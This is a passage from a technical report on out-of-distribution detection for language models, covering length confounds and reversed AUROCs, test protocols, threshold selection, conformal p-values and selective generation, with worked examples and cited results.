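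The input baseline is also handicapped because Wang and colleagues took it from the first layer, whereas Ren and colleagues took theirs from the last layer of an encoder. A first-layer state combines little information from different words, so its average over a question is close to a list of the words used. A middle or late layer might represent the question much better. The published comparison therefore shows only that this version of input distance fails on mathematics with Llama2-7B.

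The choice of layer made a large difference in a later study of agents that operate phones, computers and web browsers from screenshots. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, compared the TV Score with distances at single layers and with uncertainty scores on eight datasets. These are the AUROCs:

| Score | Smartphone | Computer | Web browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Score | 0.543 | 0.601 | 0.603 |
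| Distance at the last layer | 0.509 | 0.643 | 0.675 |
| Distance at the best layer | 0.761 | 0.897 | 0.898 |
| Entropy of the output | 0.671 | 0.575 | 0.574 |

The best single layer beat the TV Score by more than 0.2 on every platform. Wu and colleagues seem to have chosen this layer after seeing the results, since they call it the "best", and that would exaggerate its advantage. The gap between the best and last layers is still large enough to matter. A comparison on mathematics that uses only the first and last layers may therefore have missed a good detector between them.

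These results also count against the claim that the TV Score suits any task with pattern collapse. In a plot by Wu and colleagues, the output embeddings from two collections of smartphone tasks mostly overlap, which is the condition under which Wang and colleagues expected trajectories to help. But the TV Score was close to chance on these tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that the agents reason in fairly uniform ways, so the paths for familiar and unfamiliar tasks don't differ much. If this plausible explanation is right, overlapping outputs aren't enough to predict that the TV Score will work, because the paths must also differ, and a builder has to test whether they do.

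### Replication

The agent study doesn't concern mathematics, and it isn't an independent test because it shares an author with Wang's. There appears to be no independent replication of the mathematics results on a newer model, although a limited search could have missed one. Saghir tested an adapted version of the method on Qwen3-0.6B, but applied it to input tokens and to other kinds of text.

The strongest results in the literature therefore depend on two models from 2019 and 2023, one small ID dataset and very short answers. The results on the ten OOD sets are also not independent, because each comparison uses the same 240 ID test problems and, for each model, the same fine-tuning run. A replication would be most informative if it used a current model, tried several ID datasets, let the model write out its reasoning, and included the distance at every layer among the baselines.

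## Testing a detector for length effects and reversed rankings

A detector can get a good AUROC just by tracking text length. It can also get a bad one even though its features separate the two groups well. Saghir looked for both problems on four tasks, using versions of several scores that need only the input text. Each task compared ordinary ID texts with OOD texts: chatbot messages with toxic messages (ToxicChat), prompts with jailbreak prompts, tweets with hate speech, and text messages with spam. The main model was Qwen3-0.6B.

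### How length gets into a score

A distance score computed from averaged hidden states can respond to length alone, because averages over more tokens vary less. If the hidden states vary independently across tokens and every reference text has ten tokens, new ten-token texts have an average squared distance of 1 in each direction, while 40-token texts have 0.25 and four-token texts have 2.5. The detector would tend to flag short texts whatever their content.

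Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Pooling and Semantic Shift* that mixing each embedding with randomly chosen others brings the set closer together. For dot-product distance, the proved reduction is at most 0.1% of the original distance in a set of 1,000 embeddings. They argue that cosine distance shrinks faster. In their experiments, the variety of a text's content predicted how closely embeddings crowded together better than the text's length did, so crowding may affect two texts of equal length differently.

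Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, isolated the effect of length by cutting the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. With DeBERTa, a general text encoder, the average cosine similarity between comments rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. It rose from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE, an encoder trained to compare sentences, but hardly changed with mpnet, another such encoder. Subtracting the average embedding didn't remove the effect. After the subtraction, DeBERTa similarity was 0.337 at ten words, 0.026 at forty and 0.321 at 150.

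Uncertainty scores have the same problem, even when they are divided by length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) reports that perplexity and average token entropy fell as the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B grew longer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that Eigenscore, a score for detecting wrong answers, had a correlation of 0.83 with answer length on a Llama model and 0.89 on a Mistral model. The average length of several sampled answers detected errors with AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.71, while semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of sampled answers, reached 0.77 and 0.73. Wrong answers tended to be longer in these tests, so length was useful evidence, but a complex score that mostly measures length adds little to a token count.

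### D²HScore and CED

Two of the scores in Saghir's comparison come from other work. Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D²HScore*, designed theirs to detect made-up content in generated answers. One half of the score, *dispersion*, measures how widely the hidden states of an answer's $T$ tokens spread around their average $c_l$ at layer $l$:

$$D_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_l^t - c_l \rVert$$

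The method averages this over all layers. The other half, *drift*, averages the hidden states of the tokens that receive the most attention and measures how far that average moves from one layer to the next. Ding and colleagues expect a faithful answer to have varied hidden states that keep changing across layers, so a low score suggests a hallucination. On GSM8K, the AUROC for detecting wrong answers ranged from 0.62 to 0.74 across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

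Saghir applied the formulas to input tokens and reversed the sign, so that inputs with low dispersion and low drift count as unfamiliar. This version also uses the largest jump between layers instead of averaging the jumps, as the formula in Ding's paper does.

CED, which Hakyung Lee and colleagues published in 2024, compares a text with its nearest neighbours. In Saghir's version, the detector finds the three reference texts $o$ closest to the new text $x$, then appends the same additional reference texts $a$ to both. With $D$ for squared Mahalanobis distance and bars for averages, the score is

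$$s = D(x) - 0.7\,\overline{D(o)} + 0.2\,\overline{\left[D(x \oplus a) - D(o \oplus a)\right]}$$

where $x \oplus a$ is $x$ followed by $a$. If the new text has a distance of 12 and its neighbours average 10, and the distances with added text are 15 and 13, the score is $12 - 7 + 0.4 = 5.4$. The last term is large when the new text stays farther away than its neighbours even after the same words follow both.

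### Comparing texts of similar length

*Length matching* compares ID and OOD texts only within shared ranges of token length. Saghir's procedure has five steps:

1. Pool the token counts of all the test texts and divide them into up to ten bins with roughly equal numbers of texts.
2. Discard any bin that contains only ID or only OOD texts.
3. From each remaining bin, draw equal numbers of ID and OOD texts at random.
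4. Compute the AUROC over all the texts drawn.
5. Repeat with five random seeds and average the results.

Suppose a test has 50 ID texts, 40 short and 10 long, and 50 OOD texts, 10 short and 40 long. A score that only separates long texts from short ones has an AUROC of 0.80. Matching by length keeps 10 ID and 10 OOD texts in each bin, which lowers the AUROC to 0.50 but discards 60 of the 100 texts.

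The table gives AUROCs before and after matching. The last row is the Mahalanobis distance computed from Saghir's nine trajectory features.

| Score | Toxic messages | Jailbreaks | Hate speech | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CED | 0.566 / 0.520 | 0.839 / 0.626 | 0.561 / 0.573 | 0.890 / 0.828 |
| D²HScore | 0.678 / 0.504 | 0.836 / 0.455 | 0.551 / 0.514 | 0.919 / 0.530 |
| TV Score | 0.311 / 0.411 | 0.300 / 0.533 | 0.395 / 0.415 | 0.528 / 0.805 |
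| Nine features | 0.419 / 0.420 | 0.765 / 0.850 | 0.379 / 0.395 | 0.828 / 0.848 |

The input version of D²HScore appeared to detect spam very well, but it was nearly useless once the messages were matched for length. Before matching, it did best where lengths differed most. Spam messages were on average 2.3 times as long as ordinary ones, and jailbreaks were 3.3 times as long as ordinary prompts. Hateful and ordinary tweets had the same average length, and the AUROC for separating them was only 0.551 before matching.

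The first token may be responsible, because in many language models its hidden state is far larger than the others. If its size is 100 and the rest are near zero, a ten-token text has a dispersion of 18 and a 40-token text has 4.9, so the longer text looks less familiar. Saghir didn't test this explanation. The original D²HScore may not have the same weakness, because it uses only answer tokens, which come after the prompt.

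Length had the opposite effect on the TV Score. It apparently lowered the scores of the longer spam messages and hid a real difference. Matching for length raised the AUROC on spam from 0.528 to 0.805, and on toxic messages from 0.311 to 0.411, which is still below chance. A score can therefore be informative even if its raw AUROC is near 0.5.

A matched AUROC near 0.5 doesn't prove it either, because step 4 still compares short texts with long ones. With ten equally filled bins, only a tenth of the comparisons are within a bin. If length decided all the others, a score with an AUROC of 0.8 inside every bin would get only 0.53 overall, the same as D²HScore on spam. D²HScore's fall from 0.919 shows that length produced most of its raw result, but a builder should also average the AUROCs from each bin to see what remains.

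Matching also changes which texts the test covers. Only 30% of the spam task's texts remained for the nine-feature score, so its matched result provides little evidence about very short or very long messages. If unfamiliar inputs will be longer in practice, the raw AUROC may predict performance better. The matched figure helps show whether the detector picks up anything besides token count.

### Good features, reversed scores

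After matching, the nine-feature distance scored below chance on toxic messages and hate speech, but the features still contained information that the distance score failed to use. On held-out hate-speech data, a linear classifier that Saghir trained on the same nine features reached a matched AUROC of 0.644, while the distance score reached 0.444. On toxic messages the figures were 0.656 and 0.457. This isn't a fair contest between methods, because the classifier was trained on labelled examples of both kinds of text, which a detector fitted only to ID data doesn't have.

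In both tasks, the OOD group's centre was farther from the reference mean than the ID group's, but the OOD texts were more tightly clustered. As with short mathematical answers, a group's average Mahalanobis distance is the sum of a *centre term*, which measures how far its centre is from the reference mean, and a *spread term*, which measures how widely its texts are scattered around that centre. A tightly clustered group can therefore have a smaller average distance than another group even when its centre is farther away.

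Suppose a one-dimensional reference set has mean 0 and variance 1. New ID texts from the same distribution have an average squared distance from the reference mean of $0 + 1 = 1$. An OOD group with mean 0.5 and variance 0.36 has an average of $0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61$, so its members are closer on average even though its centre is farther away.

If both groups are Gaussian, ranking texts by distance gives an AUROC of about 0.43. Ranking them by position, with larger values counted as OOD, gives about 0.67. This example reproduces the hate-speech result fairly closely. The OOD texts lie mostly to one side of the reference mean, and a linear classifier can learn which side from labels. Distance is measured the same way on both sides, and it is greatest for the ID texts at the far edges.

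A narrow group is therefore especially hard to detect against a broad reference set. This may have happened in Wang's test, where geometry problems were compared with counting problems. Ordinary tweets cover more subjects than hateful ones, which might make the hateful ones cluster more tightly, but Saghir's study doesn't identify the cause.

To test how spread affects the ranking, Saghir moved the OOD points towards or away from their own centre, which stayed fixed, until their spread term equalled that of the ID texts. The differences in the table are OOD minus ID on held-out data.

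| OOD texts | Difference in center term | Difference in spread term | AUROC | AUROC with equal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic messages | +0.73 | −2.44 | 0.457 | 0.572 |
| Hate speech | +0.38 | −2.08 | 0.444 | 0.545 |
| Jailbreaks | +4.06 | −1.08 | 0.657 | 0.685 |
| Spam | +5.09 | +4.34 | 0.742 | 0.636 |

Equalizing the spread removed both reversals, although the 95% interval for hate speech still included chance. Spam became harder to detect because its larger spread no longer helped distinguish it. A deployed detector can't use this adjustment, since it requires knowing which texts are OOD. The adjustment also moves points in feature space without changing any text, so some of the new points may not correspond to anything a person could write.

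Repairs that need no OOD labels had mixed results. One variant flagged inputs whose distances were unusually small as well as those whose distances were unusually large, much as ReSCOPED does with its own statistic. This variant raised the AUROC from 0.468 to 0.502 on another set of toxic comments but lowered it from 0.831 to 0.691 on spam.

### Where the reversal recurred

Nalisnick and colleagues had already shown reversal in image models using photographs of house numbers, but the reversals in a few language tasks could still be due to chance. Saghir therefore fixed the features and the direction of the score before testing new data. In Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity ratings, the ID texts had ratings of at most 0.10 and the OOD texts at least 0.80. A first test gave an AUROC of 0.478, with a 95% interval of 0.449 to 0.506. Saghir then doubled the number of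 test examples and used a separate official test set, which gave 0.467 with an interval of 0.448 to 0.487. The larger test supports a reversal, but one so small that the score would be almost useless in either direction.

The result was clearer for irony. With ordinary tweets as ID and ironic tweets as OOD, the distance score reached 0.435 (0.396 to 0.474). The average distance to the ten nearest reference texts did no better, at 0.415, while a classifier trained on labelled tweets with the same features reached 0.614. Saghir had set a target of 0.65 in advance for the nearest-neighbour score and reported that the score missed it.

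The pattern didn't recur everywhere. In ten other evaluations for which Saghir already had the data, five AUROCs were clearly above chance and five were inconclusive. Those above chance included news categories (0.687), encyclopedia categories (0.792) and prompt injections (0.711), which try to override a system's instructions. Two collections of offensive and toxic text were slightly below 0.5, but their intervals included 0.5. Reversal seems to be a risk for particular pairs of groups, and toxicity is a frequent example.

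Changing the model made little difference. Across the four original tasks and five models from four families, 19 of 20 AUROCs fell on the same side of chance as Qwen3-0.6B's, and the other was exactly at chance. All the models received the same texts, so these results don't show whether the pattern holds on new tasks.

### Does any method win everywhere?

Saghir also compared simpler input scores after length matching. Nearest-neighbour distance here uses final-layer embeddings:

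| OOD texts | Energy | Perplexity | Nearest neighbours | Nine features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic messages | 0.607 | 0.591 | 0.336 | 0.410 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.775 | 0.760 | 0.684 | 0.847 |
| Hate speech | 0.520 | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.398 |
| Spam | 0.338 | 0.298 | 0.925 | 0.867 |
| Sports news, with world news as ID | 0.658 | 0.539 | 0.924 | 0.751 |

Nearest neighbours and the nine features fell below chance on toxic messages. Energy and perplexity stayed above chance on those messages but fell below it on spam. No method in the table stayed above chance on all five tasks. In a further comparison on six datasets of topics and user requests, final-layer nearest neighbours beat the trajectory features on all six, for example with an AUROC of 0.921 against 0.640, so using information from more layers doesn't necessarily make a better detector.

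*NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), a larger benchmark, supports a similar conclusion. It tested 19 anomaly detectors on eight text datasets, treating one category of each as anomalous. LUNAR, a neural network that uses nearest neighbours, was best on five datasets with OpenAI embeddings. On text-message spam it scored 0.719, while DATE, which looks for unusual tokens, scored 0.940. DATE was also best on email spam, and a third method was best on film reviews.

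The choice of embeddings mattered as much as the choice of detector. LUNAR scored 0.945 on Yelp reviews with the OpenAI embeddings and 0.652 with BERT embeddings. On film reviews, ten of the 19 methods scored below chance (0.5), including all eight that used BERT. Methods that don't use trajectory features can therefore score below chance too. However, Li and colleagues didn't match lengths, so length could have contributed to some of these results.

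### What this means for the mathematics results

Saghir's study doesn't refute the TV Score's strong results on mathematics, because Wang and colleagues computed the score from the answers of a fine-tuned model, whereas Saghir computed it from the inputs of a model without fine-tuning. Toxic or ironic text also needn't be new to a language model, since the pretraining data probably contained plenty of both. A low score for a toxic message may correctly indicate that the message resembles this data, even if the score is useless to a moderator.

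The study has other limits. It has one author and tests models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters. The jailbreaks and ordinary prompts came from different sources, so differences in style could help separate them even when their lengths match. Saghir also selected the nine features using labels from the original four tasks, although repeating the selection with each task left out in turn kept that task's AUROC on the same side of chance.

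The published mathematics comparisons don't match questions or answers by length, so they still need the same checks. With matching, a high AUROC could stay high, as it did for spam with the nine features, or fall close to chance.

### A test protocol

These findings suggest a procedure for testing any of the scores:

1. **Fix the score first.** Choose the layer, the settings and the direction before looking at the test labels. Reversing a score of 0.444 after the fact turns it into 0.556, but this measures how well the groups separate, not how well the original detector works. Using labelled validation data to choose the direction is legitimate if the report of the results says so. It may not transfer, since a detector reversed to catch hate speech would give spam the wrong ranking.

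2. **Test length by itself.** Compute the AUROC of the token count. Then replace each OOD text with a held-out ID text of the same length and run the detector again. If an AUROC of 0.90 falls only to 0.85, length explains most of the result. Liu and Shu used a similar test on an apparent difference in how two political groups' comments had changed over time, and random comments of equal length reproduced 81% of it.

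3. **Match lengths.** Report the raw AUROC, the matched AUROC, the average within bins and the share of texts retained. For an output score, match the answers as well as the questions, because a short question can have a long answer.

4. **Match the format.** Put ID and OOD texts in the same template, with the same conventions for line breaks, decimals and formulas. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that classifiers trained on hidden states to recognize malicious prompts relied on phrasing, formatting and trigger words. Santilli and colleagues make a related point about tests of uncertainty scores: any property that biases both the score and the labels can distort the AUROC, not just length.

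5. **Use several kinds of shift.** Include near and far shifts, changes of topic and tone, and at least one narrow OOD group against a broad reference set. Give the result for each, because an average of 0.9 and 0.4 would hide the reversal.

6. **Investigate results below 0.5.** Compute the center and spread terms and train a classifier on the same features. If the classifier works on new examples, the builder should change the score before replacing the features.

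7. **Report intervals.** Resample the test texts and repeat the matching each time. With 100 texts in each group, an AUROC near 0.5 has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.08, so 0.45 could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each group it is about ±0.025. Matching can leave far fewer texts than the original test had. Saghir's held-out jailbreak test ended with 18 in each group and an interval from 0.488 to 0.853. The reference set should vary too, since a detector fitted to another 250 familiar texts may rank the same inputs differently.

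## Setting the threshold

An AUROC covers every possible threshold, but a working detector needs one.

### A percentile of the familiar scores

The simplest method needs only ID data. The builder scores ID examples that were not used to fit the detector, then sets the threshold at a high percentile of those scores. With the 95th percentile, about 5% of future ID inputs should score above the threshold.

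The share of OOD inputs above the threshold remains unknown, and a good AUROC doesn't guarantee that it will be large. In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used newsgroup posts as ID and sentence pairs from a test of logical inference as OOD. Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.84, but at a threshold based on ID scores it caught none of the OOD inputs. This can happen if the OOD scores cluster around the 84th percentile of the ID scores, so that each OOD score is higher than about 84% of the ID scores but still below the threshold.

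### The Youden point

A builder who has OOD examples can use the *Youden point*, the threshold that maximizes the share of OOD examples caught minus the share of ID examples wrongly flagged. This threshold also maximizes the sum in Wang's definition of the detection problem, because that sum is the difference plus 1. It gives both error rates equal weight, as *Evaluating cutpoints for the MHI-5 and MCS using the GHQ-12* notes for medical questionnaires.

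The detector from the start of the report gives ID inputs scores of 1, 2, 4 and 7 and OOD inputs scores of 4, 5, 6 and 9. Flagging scores of 4 or more catches all the OOD inputs and wrongly flags half of the ID ones, so the gap between the two rates is 0.5. Flagging scores of 5 or more catches 75% of the OOD inputs and wrongly flags 25% of the ID ones, which gives the same gap. But in a service with 9,900 ID inputs and 100 OOD ones, the lower threshold would catch 25 more OOD inputs and raise 2,475 more false alarms.

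Choosing the threshold that performs best on a sample also makes the detector look better than it is. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, thresholds optimized on samples of 100 people overstated the share of depressed people detected by an average of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points for samples of 1,000.

### Wang's online test

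Wang and colleagues used the Youden point to test whether their scores could classify new problems one at a time. For each random draw of 240 OOD problems, they found the Youden point using those problems and the 240 MultiArith test problems. They then applied it to the remaining problems in the same OOD dataset and reported the share flagged as "accuracy". These are the averages for Llama2-7B:

| Shift | TV Score | Input distance | Output distance |
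|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 94.7% | 73.4% | 54.1% |
| Near | 90.3% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

AddSub was again the exception. The TV Score caught 74.1% of its problems, fewer than input distance (79.2%) or output distance (78.1%).

The test is easier than real use because the threshold was set using OOD problems of the same kind as those used in the test. Accuracy was also measured only on OOD problems, so false alarms weren't counted and a detector that flagged everything would score 100%.

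Output distance on GSM8K shows how misleading this can be, with an accuracy of 75.3% but an AUROC of only 0.354. If a threshold catches a share $T$ of OOD inputs and wrongly flags a share $F$ of ID inputs, the AUROC is at least $T(1-F)$, because every OOD input it catches scores higher than every ID input it doesn't flag. Here $0.753(1-F)$ can't exceed 0.354, so the detector must have flagged at least about 53% of ID inputs.

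The TV Score does much better on the same kind of check. The Youden point maximizes the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so the gap there is at least as large as at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD problems. On far shifts, the false-alarm rate at that 95% threshold (FPR95) was 5.21%, so the gap at the Youden point was at least 89.8 points. The Youden threshold caught 94.7% of OOD problems, so its false-alarm rate was at most about 5%. On near shifts, where FPR95 was 28.39%, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 24%.

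### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Wang's benchmark contains equal numbers of ID and OOD problems, but most requests to a real service are probably familiar. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector catches 95 of those 100. The number of false alarms then depends on the other 9,900 inputs. *Precision* is the share of flagged inputs that are really OOD:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Precision, 1% OOD | Precision, 50% OOD |
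|---|---|---|---|
| 28.39% (near shift) | about 2,811 | 3.3% | 77% |
| 5.21% (far shift) | about 516 | 15.6% | 95% |

The AUROC is the same at both rates of OOD inputs. For half of the alarms to be correct when 1% of inputs are OOD, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.96%. A builder may still accept 516 false alarms if flagged requests only go to a slower model, but probably not if the system refuses to answer them.

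### Conformal p-values

*Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that use held-out data to attach statistical guarantees to a model's output. For OOD detection, it converts a score into a p-value by comparing it with the scores of $n$ ID examples, the *calibration set*:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores} \ge s(x)}{n + 1}$$

Suppose there are 99 calibration scores, and a new input scores higher than all but three of them. Its p-value is $(1+3)/(99+1) = 0.04$. A detector that flags p-values of 0.05 or less would flag this input, while one with a limit of 0.01 would not.

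The limit also bounds the false-alarm rate. If the new input is ID, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five. This holds for any score, good or bad, as long as the new ID input and the calibration examples are *exchangeable*, meaning every order of the 100 examples is equally likely. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. Ties only make the p-value larger, so the bound still holds.

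A p-value of 0.04 doesn't mean the input has a 4% chance of being ID, because that chance also depends on how rare OOD inputs are. The bound also doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any OOD inputs. For example, with 99 calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so a detector with a limit of 0.005 would never flag an input.

The conformal threshold may be almost the same as a percentile. With 99 calibration scores and a limit of 0.05, the detector flags anything above the fifth-highest score. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compares conformal thresholds with ones chosen on a validation set, using classifiers that screen email for phishing and spam. The target false-alarm rate was 1%. For a fine-tuned BERT model, which produced 1,176 distinct scores, the rate was 0.8% with the validation threshold and 0.6% with the conformal one.

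The difference was larger with Claude Sonnet 4, which returned only 11 distinct scores when prompted for a probability. Switching from the validation threshold to the conformal one reduced the share of legitimate emails wrongly flagged from 4.0% to 0.8%, but it also reduced the share of unwanted emails caught from 93.8% to 87.5%. The validation threshold missed the target by three points, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone because the validation set contained 1,705 legitimate emails. Ties may be the cause, since a small change in the threshold can change the result for every email that shares a score.

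### The luck of the calibration set

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) emphasize in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the conformal bound holds on average over all the calibration sets a builder might have drawn. The builder has only one of these sets, and the true false-alarm rate varies between them, following a known Beta distribution when scores are continuous. With 99 scores and a limit of 5%, the true rate exceeds 5% for about 45% of calibration sets and 8% for roughly one in ten.

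The typical relative error is about $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, where $n$ is the number of calibration examples and $\alpha$ is the limit. For a limit of 1%, this is 32% with 1,000 examples and 10% with 10,000. Bates and colleagues also provide a correction that makes the bound hold for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration examples, the correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the detector flags fewer inputs, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution.

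Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) extend the argument to benchmarks in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*. An AUROC or FPR95 from a finite test set can be too optimistic by chance, so they propose more conservative versions of both. The direction of the inequality in their p-value formula is worth checking before implementing it. The printed formula counts calibration scores at or below the new one, which suits Bates's paper, where low scores indicate outliers. In Novello's paper, high scores indicate OOD inputs, so the printed formula would give the least familiar inputs the largest p-values.

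### Testing many inputs or combining several scores

For a batch of inputs, such as a day's requests, a builder can limit the share of alarms that are false. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the first $k$ inputs. The expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs is then at most $\alpha$. Bates and colleagues proved that this bound holds on average over calibration sets, even though p-values computed from the same calibration set aren't independent.

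Small p-values require a large calibration set. To flag 95 of 10,000 inputs with false alarms making up at most 20% of the flags on average, the 95th smallest p-value must be no more than 0.0019, which is impossible with fewer than 526 calibration scores.

Some standard tests raise too many false alarms when all their p-values are computed from the same calibration set. One is Fisher's method, which combines the p-values of a batch to test whether it contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues showed that with large samples and three times as many test inputs as calibration examples, Fisher's method at a nominal 5% level raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time.

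A related procedure combines several scores for one input, which might help when no single score works on every task. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) adapts it from OOD detection to detecting wrong answers. It calculates a p-value for each score using a calibration set of questions that the model usually answers correctly, then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With four scores and a false-alarm limit of 10%, the cut-offs are about 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048, before a small safety margin. The detector raises an alarm if any p-value is at or below the cut-off for its rank. For example, the p-values 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.30 would raise an alarm because the third is below 0.036, even though the smallest is above 0.012.

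Li, Magesh and Veeravalli tested the combination of scores on four language models and two question-answering datasets. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it detected the most wrong answers in three of the eight settings and was never far behind the best single score. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, it detected 88.0%, while the single scores detected between 57.3% and 86.6%. Its main benefit seems to be protection against choosing a bad score. However, the experiments don't test the theoretical guarantee, because the cut-offs were adjusted empirically to reach the 10% rate and the 1,000 calibration examples were fewer than the theory requires.

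### Two conformal detectors for language models

Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, designed a detector for models that specialize in one field. It relies on the hypothesis that a specialized model's answer to a familiar question survives more damage to the network:

1. Generate an answer, and find the 30 most active neurons in one layer at its last token.
2. Switch off these neurons five at a time, generating a new answer after each step.
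3. Ask a second language model whether the meaning has changed. The fewer neurons it takes to change the answer, the higher the OOD score.
4. Convert the score into a conformal p-value.
5. Repeat for layers 7, 15 and 22, average the three p-values and double the result.

The doubling keeps the false-alarm bound valid even though the three p-values depend on each other. For example, p-values of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08 give a combined value of 0.10.

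With EYE-LLaMA, a model for eye medicine, the combined method had an AUROC of 0.83 on questions about Covid and 0.91 on general medical exam questions. With MentaLLaMA, a mental-health model, it reached 0.95 and 0.96. The false-alarm rate stayed within the limits for EYE-LLaMA but exceeded some of the higher ones for MentaLLaMA, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to unrepresentative calibration data. If no layer's answer changes, which happened with 3% of EYE-LLaMA's questions, the detector treats the question as in-distribution by default. The method is slow because one question can require up to about 18 extra answers.

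For EYE-LLaMA on the Covid questions, the AUROC was 0.53 using the raw score from layer 7 and 0.77 using its p-value. Converting scores to p-values preserves their order, apart from new ties, so it shouldn't improve the AUROC this much. The raw-score and p-value versions may have handled questions with unchanged answers differently.

SCOPE checks an input before the model answers, using the hidden state of the input's last token. At every layer, it trains a simple classifier to distinguish ID examples from a development set of OOD examples. It keeps the layer with the best AUROC on other development examples, then sets the threshold on separate ID calibration data. With $M$ calibration examples and a target rate $\varepsilon$, the false-alarm rate is at most $\varepsilon + 1/(M+1)$.

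In the main comparison on Llama2-7B, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.958 on Banking77, a collection of bank customers' requests, against 0.671 for Mahalanobis distance. Its FPR95 was 18%, against 83%. The comparison favours the classifier because it learned from OOD examples. In another test, which divided Banking77 into 38 familiar and 39 unfamiliar kinds of request, the classifier's AUROC was only 0.45 and it caught 4% of the unfamiliar requests. Mahalanobis distance at the selected layer reached 0.70 and caught 18%. The development examples may have resembled the test data less here, and Li and colleagues acknowledge in SCOPE that performance depends on this resemblance.

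SCOPE also monitors whether a stream of requests triggers more alarms than expected. It starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by one factor after each alarm and another after each accepted request. If the expected alarm rate is 5% and the builder wants to detect a rise to 20%, the factors are $0.20/0.05 = 4$ and $0.80/0.95 \approx 0.84$. Evidence above 20 indicates a change, with at most a 5% chance of a false result however long the monitoring lasts. At an alarm rate of 20%, evidence growing at its average rate passes 20 after about 21 requests. But if only 1% of requests are OOD, the alarm rate rises from 5% to about 6%, and the evidence tends to shrink. The 5% limit on false results assumes that the true false-alarm rate is within its bound, but an unlucky calibration set can leave the rate above it.

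### What voids the guarantee

Reusing training data for calibration is the easiest mistake to avoid. In Wang's experiment, the 360 fine-tuning problems would be a poor calibration set because the model and the reference distribution were both fitted to them. Half of the 240 test problems could have been used instead, leaving the other half to measure false alarms. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 calibration examples and this order of work: train, validate, freeze the scorer, calibrate on separate data, then deploy. Any change to the model or the prompt requires a new calibration.

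Changes in familiar traffic are harder to control. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate Enron emails and tested it on legitimate emails from another collection, the false-alarm rate was 2.1% instead of the intended 1%. The result was much worse in the SCOPE experiments, where Mahalanobis distance flagged all the ordinary banking requests that a language model had paraphrased without changing what the customer wanted. If customers started using an AI assistant to write their messages, a detector like this could reject nearly all their legitimate requests.

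Unlabelled OOD inputs in the calibration set cause the opposite problem. Suppose 50 of 999 calibration examples are OOD and score higher than all the others. With a limit of 1%, the detector flags a new input only if at most nine calibration scores are at least as high. It would catch only about 20% of new inputs from the same OOD source.

The detector can also distort its own future calibration data. If a builder repeatedly resets the threshold to flag 5% of familiar requests, using only requests that the previous version accepted, each round removes the highest-scoring 5% of the remaining familiar traffic. After ten rounds, only about 60% of familiar traffic would still pass. To prevent this, the builder can have people label a random sample of all requests, including flagged ones, and calibrate on those they confirm as familiar.

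## Predicting whether an answer will be good enough to give

An unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to a bad answer. Ren and colleagues measured the quality of their models' outputs as well as distance from the training data. Human raters scored 100 summaries from each of four sources from 1 to 5, and Ren's group divided the scores by 5. The group scored translations with BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares each output with a human translation and usually gives a score between 0 and 1. The table lists the average quality scores and the AUROC of relative distance as a detector, using output distance for summaries and input distance for translations.

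| Task | Source | AUROC for detection | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | BBC articles (ID) | – | 0.70 |
| Summary | CNN/DailyMail | 0.958 | 0.62 |
| Summary | Reddit stories | 0.998 | 0.45 |
| Summary | Chat dialogues | 0.998 | 0.38 |
| Translation | Held-out ID sentences | – | 0.67 |
| Translation | Law | 0.389 | 0.78 |
| Translation | News, 2014 | 0.798 | 0.73 |
| Translation | Medical | 0.840 | 0.64 |
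| Translation | IT | 0.959 | 0.59 |
| Translation | Koran | 0.957 | 0.49 |

A detector could pick out CNN and DailyMail articles almost perfectly, but their summaries were only slightly worse than those of BBC articles. The 2014 news sentences also tended to look unfamiliar, yet the model translated them better than sentences that looked familiar. Refusing every input that looks new would discard many good outputs and still let bad ones through, since the BBC summaries averaged only 3.5 out of 5.

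Broad pretraining may explain the good outputs on unfamiliar inputs. A familiar input can still be hard, for example because it is ambiguous or depends on a fact the model never learned. Novelty is some guide to quality, since the worst outputs in the table came from very distant sources, but a builder needs to predict quality itself.

### Selective generation

*Selective generation* means answering when the output is expected to be good and abstaining otherwise. In a product, abstaining may mean hiding a summary or disabling the translation button. The system needs a score that ranks inputs, whatever their source, by the likely quality of the output.

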